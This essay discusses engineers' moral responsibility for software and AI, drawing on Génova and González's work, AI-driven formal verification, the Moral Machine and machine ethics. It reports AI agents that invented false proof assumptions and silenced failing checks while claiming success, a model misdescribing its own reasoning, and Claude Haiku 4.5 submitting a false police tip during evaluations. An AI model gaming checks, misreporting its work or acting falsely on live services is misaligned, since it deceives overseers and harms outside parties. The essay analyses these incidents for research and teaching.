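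Directness is harder to define, and Génova and González explain it through cases. In the first, robbers use an ordinary word processor to plan a robbery. Its makers could have foreseen that some of their many users would be criminals, but they are not responsible because the robbery is not a direct consequence of their work. In the second, someone designs a program to spy on banking transactions and commit fraud, and another person runs it. The designer is clearly responsible. In both cases a user decides to commit the crime, so a consequence can be direct even when someone else acts in between. The cases differ in what the designer built the software to do.

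In the third case, a user in an emergency misreads the interface and causes serious harm. The designer's purpose does not settle whether the designer is responsible, because the designer wanted the user to read the screen correctly. Génova and colleagues say only that "maybe" the designer is not completely free of responsibility, and that the harm is not so clearly a direct consequence of bad design. Their own notion of role responsibility would support a stronger conclusion. Suppose that on a hospital monitor the button that silences an alarm for a minute looks just like the button that turns it off for good. It is an interface designer's job to prevent users from confusing the two, and hospital staff are often in a hurry, so it is hard to see why the designer should escape blame.

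Designers also foresee some harmful uses that they do not intend. Suppose a company sells a tracking app to worried parents, knowing that some buyers will use it to stalk a former partner. By the standard applied to the word processor, this is misuse, and the company is not responsible. But the harm is serious, and the company could cheaply make the app notify the person it tracks. The direct-and-foreseeable test ignores the cost of prevention, which often decides whether people blame a manufacturer.

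In 1999 two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, adopted a code of ethics for software engineers, which Génova and colleagues regard as an example of moderate deontologism. They point out that the code looks like a list of rules, but that many of those rules, such as the duty to test properly, are about how to consider consequences. Many of the clauses they quote concern truthfulness, and the preamble makes the health, safety and welfare of the public primary. A moderate consequentialist could accept all of this, though, because giving the public's welfare priority doesn't mean that certain acts are never permitted.

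Betz and Penzenstadler (2024), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, object that Génova and colleagues offer no methods or tools for assessing an engineer's choices. They are right that the text offers none. Génova and colleagues would answer that no algorithm can produce ethical decisions, but a method need not be an algorithm. Betz and Penzenstadler suggest, for instance, that teams raise ethical issues in their daily meetings and record how they settled them. A team that did this would at least have evidence of what it had foreseen. The 2007 article adds that engineers' education should include virtue ethics, which concerns character and good habits and so suits a theory that leaves so much to personal judgment.

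### Who may judge an engineer?

Génova and colleagues argue that the consequences of software are hard to predict, and that someone outside the profession, who cannot predict them well, is therefore "not properly qualified to make ethical judgments about the matter".

The premise is reasonable for many technical questions. A journalist may not know whether a competent programmer would have caught a bug. But a moral judgment also requires a view of whether the risk was acceptable, and expertise in software gives engineers no special authority on that. An outsider can ask experts about the bug and then decide whether the risk was acceptable, much as judges and juries hear expert witnesses before deciding a case. Génova and colleagues begin their own paper with the ordinary person who cries out that a law is unjust, and they do not ask whether that person has studied law.

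Outsiders sometimes predict the effects of software better than engineers do. A nurse, for example, knows more than most programmers about how people read a screen during a cardiac arrest. Génova and colleagues write that predicting the social consequences of software is generally outside engineers' competence, and that engineers do not need training in social science. By their own reasoning, engineers would then be unqualified to judge those consequences. Betz and Penzenstadler, by contrast, want software engineers to learn long-term thinking and how to assess environmental impacts.

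It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody should judge an engineer's work without first finding out what engineers in that position could have known. This would protect engineers from uninformed blame without making the profession the only judge of its own members.

### When software can be proved correct

What engineers can know about their software has changed since 2006. Génova and colleagues wrote then that computer science could not, in general, formally prove that software works properly, so engineers could only test it. They compared the software engineer to a bridge builder, who takes the precautions well known in the profession and is not responsible if the bridge collapses anyway. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof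 covers.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that this work took a few weeks. Each proof shows that a small test program built on a library will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing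 had missed.

Other groups have verified software that hundreds of millions of people depend on. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, had an AI system prove the correctness of a cryptographic library that Signal uses. The proof took 11.4 hours and $467 in AI model fees, whereas the library's developers had needed three people and five months. The comparison somewhat favors the AI system, because Sun and colleagues gave it the statements to prove and a stock of trusted mathematical facts. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of code, with wide variation.

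Génova and colleagues' argument is compatible with this news, because they tied it to software engineering "as we know it nowadays". If engineers must take reasonable precautions, and a precaution that once took months of specialist work now costs a few hundred dollars, they should take it more often. The maintainers of a cryptographic library could once say that they had tested it thoroughly and that nobody could expect more. That defence is now weaker if a cheap proof attempt would have exposed a memory error. It is still a good defence for the developers of a small firm's booking system, where the stakes are low and nobody has written down exactly what the program should do.

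When proofs take less work, some of the engineer's responsibility also shifts to getting the specification right. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes supervising AI agents that wrote and verified security software, and estimates from a single comparison that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake surfaced only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent one. An engineer who knows of such cases can foresee that a proof will not catch errors in what the specification leaves out, and so has a duty to test the program against independent programs as well.

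The agents are another foreseeable source of error. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had proved 97.1% of what it had to, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on assumptions the agent had invented, all but one of them false. Philipp's agent silenced checks it could not pass and reported success. Sun and colleagues found that instructions to the agent did not prevent this and that automatic checks were necessary. An engineer who accepts an agent's report without any automatic check can hardly claim that a resulting failure was unforeseeable.

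Engineers also have to be careful about what they tell customers. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes short programs for a proof checker. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those it accepted contained no statement of what the result should be. The checker had confirmed only that these programs were well formed and would finish running, which is much less than a customer would understand by "verified". The ACM/IEEE code requires engineers to be accurate about their software and to avoid misleading claims as well as false ones.

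Some mistakes are still difficult to catch automatically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break the unwritten rules of how a program should work, and these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The misread screen is even harder to catch. Philipp writes that no proof can express whether an interface is smooth or visually acceptable. A team could prove that the hospital monitor never crashes and that each button does what its specification requires, and a nurse could still press the wrong one. The designer has to watch nurses use the monitor to foresee that mistake.

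## How do they connect engineers' responsibility with the ethics of AI?

Génova and González's writing on AI builds on a point they made about engineers in a 2006 paper. Génova and colleagues limited an engineer's responsibility to direct and foreseeable consequences, but admitted that both words are vague. They concluded that "ethical principles cannot be used as the input to an ethical algorithm" that generates decisions, so engineers have to judge each case themselves. They ended the paper by describing engineers as free people with a responsibility "that cannot be transferred to others".

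In 2006 this was a warning to engineers who might hide behind a code of ethics. It matters more now, because engineers build systems that recommend whom to hire or decide when a car should brake. Génova and González returned to the idea in two articles, from 2022 and 2023, with Valentín Moreno, a computer scientist at Carlos III. In the later article, *Machine Ethics*, they say they want to learn about human ethics by asking what a machine would need in order to behave well. They do not aim to solve the technical problem of making machines do so.

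### Programmed ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines themselves behave ethically. In programmed ethics, someone writes moral rules into the machine in advance. Génova and colleagues use the example of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction of the 1940s. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The other two require it to obey people and to protect itself, unless this conflicts with a higher law.

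Génova and colleagues know that these laws are naive. They use the First Law because they think any machine ethics will face the same three fundamental problems: what a human being is (or, more generally, a being with worth), what it is to act intentionally, and how to evaluate intentional acts and their consequences.

A robot that must protect humans has to recognise them. It may have to decide whether a shape moving in the shadows by the road is a person or an animal. If its designers also want to protect animals or intelligent machines, a biological test will not be enough, and they will need what Génova and colleagues call an "ethical dignity test". The test would also have to withstand deception, because armies use decoys and a humanoid robot could pose as a child. This is a serious problem for weapons, but less so for cars, which can be designed to brake for anything that might be a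 person, at the expense of some unnecessary stops. The designers have to decide which mistake is worse, but they don't need a definition of humanity to do so.

The robot also has to predict what its acts will cause. If only immediate effects count, a killer robot could arrange a death for next week and escape blame. Génova and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and others that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm humans. This limits engineers less than it may seem to, because an engineer only has to show that one system is safe. Similarly, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, but the proofs that Claude wrote in 2026 establish whether particular test programs will. The greater obstacle is that nobody has a precise specification of "harm".

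Génova and colleagues think classical ethics avoids the problem of prediction because it starts from what a person intends. They therefore reword the First Law so that a robot may not *intend* to injure anyone. But the new wording requires explaining what it means for a robot to intend something, which raises questions about free will and whether the robot is a subject.

Finally, the robot must rank the results. A child-care robot has to compare the pleasure of playing with the pleasure of a sweet, and both with the child's health and education. To compare them by calculation, it needs a number and a weight for each, and Génova and colleagues regard such weights as rather arbitrary. They had argued earlier that consequentialism needs a standard of value, and the designers of such a robot have to write that standard down.

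### Learned ethics

Designers who cannot state the right rules can have a program extract patterns from people's judgments. Génova and colleagues call this learned ethics and explain it with an example about school essays. Suppose a program can measure an essay's spelling, readability and originality, but nobody knows how much each should count. Teachers compare essays two at a time and say which is better, without having to define literary quality. The program then adjusts the weight of each measure until its formula agrees with most of the teachers' choices.

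Génova and González use the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as their moral example. Visitors see a driverless car that cannot avoid killing someone and choose between two outcomes, such as the deaths of two passengers or five pedestrians. The researchers collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

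An invented formula shows how such answers could become a rule. Give each group of people in the car's path a score, and let the car spare the group with the higher one:

score = a × (number of people) + b × (number of children)

If most visitors would save one child rather than two adults, the weights must satisfy a + b > 2a, so b must be greater than a. The program found weights that fit the answers; nobody decided that being a child should count for more than a second adult's life. If visitors also preferred to save executives rather than homeless people (the Moral Machine included both), a program that recorded social status would give high status a positive weight.

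Génova and colleagues object, first, that such a formula lacks an explanation. Its only support is that it agrees with the people surveyed, as its designers built it to do. A morally serious decision needs reasons, and "most people chose this" does not show that the choice is right. They also say that it is impossible to explain why a learned formula works.

That last claim is too strong. Anyone can read the weights in the invented formula and see what caused a decision, but the weights lack a justification. In a large neural network the causes are also hard to find, though researchers have made progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another calculated the last digit. When the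 researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method children learn at school, which it had not used.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the worry about opacity is still reasonable. Even a complete trace would not justify a program's recommendation. If a trace showed that a parole program relied on a prisoner's postcode, the engineers could no longer say they had no way to find out what caused the recommendation, but they would still have to judge whether relying on the postcode was fair.

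According to the objection about bias, a program that imitates people will reproduce their biases. The majority may be biased, and bias is wrong even when most people share it, so agreement with the majority cannot be what makes a decision right. In *A Lesson From AI*, a summary of the first article with Moreno, Wright (2022) suggests that explainability can help reduce bias, for example by letting people check whether the data are representative. That helps when the sample is skewed, but a program trained on a representative sample of a biased population will still reproduce that population's bias.

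Someone who thinks ethics is only opinion can reject the third premise, but would then have trouble saying what is wrong with a biased algorithm. A more promising reply is that people's judgments include criticism of their own biases. Génova and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which people preferred driverless cars that save the most lives, but opposed laws requiring this and wanted to ride in cars that protect their passengers. A vote would record these answers unchanged, whereas a Socratic teacher would ask people to reconcile them. A program could then learn from the answers they gave afterwards. This might reduce bias, although the designers would have to decide which changes were improvements.

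Génova and colleagues' third objection to learning ethics from surveys concerns whom to ask. Researchers would presumably leave out sadists, but to do so they must already believe that sadism is bad, so some of their moral knowledge comes before the survey. They could instead include everyone and rely on sadists being rare, but giving every answer equal weight is also a moral choice. In practice, the Moral Machine's volunteers were mostly young, college-educated men.

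### Did anyone propose to follow the majority?

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public preferences but should know about them, because people may refuse to buy, or share the road with, cars whose rules they find offensive. A government can reasonably want this information even if it then decides to ignore social status.

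However, some researchers did take the position that Génova and colleagues criticized. Three of the Moral Machine's creators worked with Noothigattu and others on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), which used the website's data to build a program that settles new dilemmas by combining predicted votes. The three objections apply much better to that program than to the survey.

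Training doesn't have to copy a majority, either. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written constitution, and the version it published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. The company leaves most conflicts to the model's judgment but adds a few hard constraints that no benefit can override, such as never helping anyone build biological weapons. This looks a lot like moderate deontologism. Anthropic also hopes Claude will be wise and virtuous, whereas in 2023 Génova and colleagues wrote that machine ethics had ignored virtue ethics because it is hard to turn into rules or calculations.

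Anthropic's constitution casts doubt on the 2006 claim by Génova, González and Fraga that vague principles could not be used in an algorithm. Language models routinely apply vague words such as "reasonable" to cases that nobody listed in advance. They make mistakes, but vagueness alone no longer prevents a machine from producing a sensible moral answer. The part of the claim about responsibility is more defensible. Someone at Anthropic had to choose the principles, just as someone has to choose whom to survey, and the company cannot pass that choice on to the model.

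### Training and teaching

Génova and colleagues would probably answer that Claude has still only been trained. They write that machine learning and explicit programming both produce mechanical behaviour that follows rules. They distinguish five levels of human pedagogy: conditioning, instruction, training, formation and education. They think that teaching ethics through only the first three would be indoctrination, because a student also has to develop a conscience and a critical sense.

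Génova and González therefore want teachers to go beyond rules, imitation and closed dilemmas with two options, and to encourage students to invent new ways of doing good. For example, an engineer faced with the Moral Machine's choice of victims can ask why the car was going too fast to stop. They also use the story "Robotic Dilemmas" in class to help students discuss what a machine would lack.

This argument is less convincing when applied to machines. Even if teaching is more than training, and ethics more than a code, machines might still learn ethics in some other way. To rule that out, Génova and colleagues need their further claim that a program is "in a way" closed to novelty. That claim was easier to believe about a formula with fixed weights than it is about a model that can discuss a moral problem its developers never considered.

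Génova and González concede that robots may learn to do the right thing, and that it is important that they do. A pedestrian needs a self-driving car to stop, whether or not it aspires to be good. But they deny that correct behaviour is all there is to an ethical life. A reader can agree with this and still want engineers to work hard on making robots behave correctly.

### Who answers for a machine?

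Génova connected these problems with the engineering profession in a September 2023 article for the Spanish journal *El Basilisco*. Its title, as listed by Consorcio Madroño, links explainability and rationality with the engineer's professional responsibility. His chapter in *Inteligencia artificial* (2024), a monograph from Spain's Fundación CYD, discusses responsibility in detail.

For Génova, the first thing to evaluate is what a system is for, because engineers design every technology for some end. A program that finds patterns in cancer patients' scans differs morally from one that profiles shoppers from their search history. When a system only advises a person, that person should receive reasons along with the recommendation. Génova is glad that people resist advice that comes without an argument.

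Other systems act alone, and Génova does not insist on a human in the loop, a person who makes every final decision. A meat grinder should stop at once when it detects a worker's hand, and AI would lose one of its main advantages if someone always had to approve its decisions.

When an ordinary product fails, people look for fault among those who designed, built or used it. A surgeon who operates with a kitchen knife cannot blame the manufacturer. Fault is harder to assign when a learning system fails, because the programmers did not decide what it should do in each situation. They designed it to find a successful strategy from experience, and it leaves the factory "half-designed", as Génova puts it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

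One solution is to hold the designer or manufacturer responsible in every case and require exhaustive tests. Génova calls this the traditional engineering approach and recognizes that it gives the people who know the system best something to lose if they are reckless. But he thinks relying on it alone would mean giving up some of the most useful applications of learning. He does not say exactly how to divide responsibility instead.

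Génova argues that a machine cannot be responsible because it is not free. Better technology would not change this, he argues, because people make machines to serve their purposes, and something designed for a purpose cannot be free. That last claim is debatable, since parents sometimes have a child in order to have an heir, and the child is no less free. Génova distinguishes making a thing from begetting a child, but he would still need to show why this difference in origin means a machine cannot be free.

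A crowd cannot take the responsibility either. If a car followed the Moral Machine's answers, its behaviour would result from a vote calculated in advance. Neither the manufacturer, nor the owner, nor any one of the thousands who answered would have decided what the car does in a particular emergency. Génova concludes that putting such a car on the road at all is probably the irresponsible act.

It seems to follow that the people who build and release a system are responsible for what it does. Génova does not draw this general conclusion, but it fits his remark about the car and the 2006 claim that engineers cannot transfer their responsibility. The conclusion does not depend on his view of freedom, because an employer who gives an untrained employee the keys to a crane is responsible for the risk even though the employee is a free person.

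### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent incident shows how the 2006 test might work for AI, though Génova and González did not make this application themselves. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

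The tip looks like a direct consequence of Anthropic's activity. In the 2006 word processor example, robbers chose to misuse someone else's product. Here the company was running its own model, and no criminal intervened between its work and the tip to the police. Anthropic could call the harm indirect only by treating Claude as the independent wrongdoer, which Génova thinks a machine cannot be.

Whether the tip was foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that Claude would write to this police force about a murder, but it was much easier to predict that a model with access to live websites would sometimes submit something false through one of them. Génova, González and Fraga do not say how specific a prediction has to be. If it had to be exact, the makers of the least predictable systems would have the best excuse, so the test should be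 whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.

Anthropic had ways to reduce the risk, such as using copies of websites or blocking form submissions. After the incidents, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This shows that the precaution was possible, but it doesn't prove that allowing access earlier was careless, since a model may behave differently on a realistic site than on an imitation. Whether it was careless depends on what the staff knew in July and how much they needed the live web.

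The spam filter does not change the moral judgment much. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but the 2006 test concerns foreseeable consequences rather than actual ones. A false tip about a murder could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The case is also a reason to prefer the 2006 test to the emphasis on intention in *Machine Ethics*. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic intended to deceive the police, so someone judging mainly by intentions would find little to blame. Génova and colleagues also tell teachers to consider unwanted consequences, and the tip is a good reason to keep that advice.

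Responsibility then depends on each person's role. Those who gave the model access to live websites answer for that decision, those who designed the task answer for its limits, and managers answer for whether anyone was assigned to check what the model did. The two-month delay is the hardest part to excuse. A learning system's unpredictability may explain why nobody expected the tip, but it is also a reason to check the records sooner.
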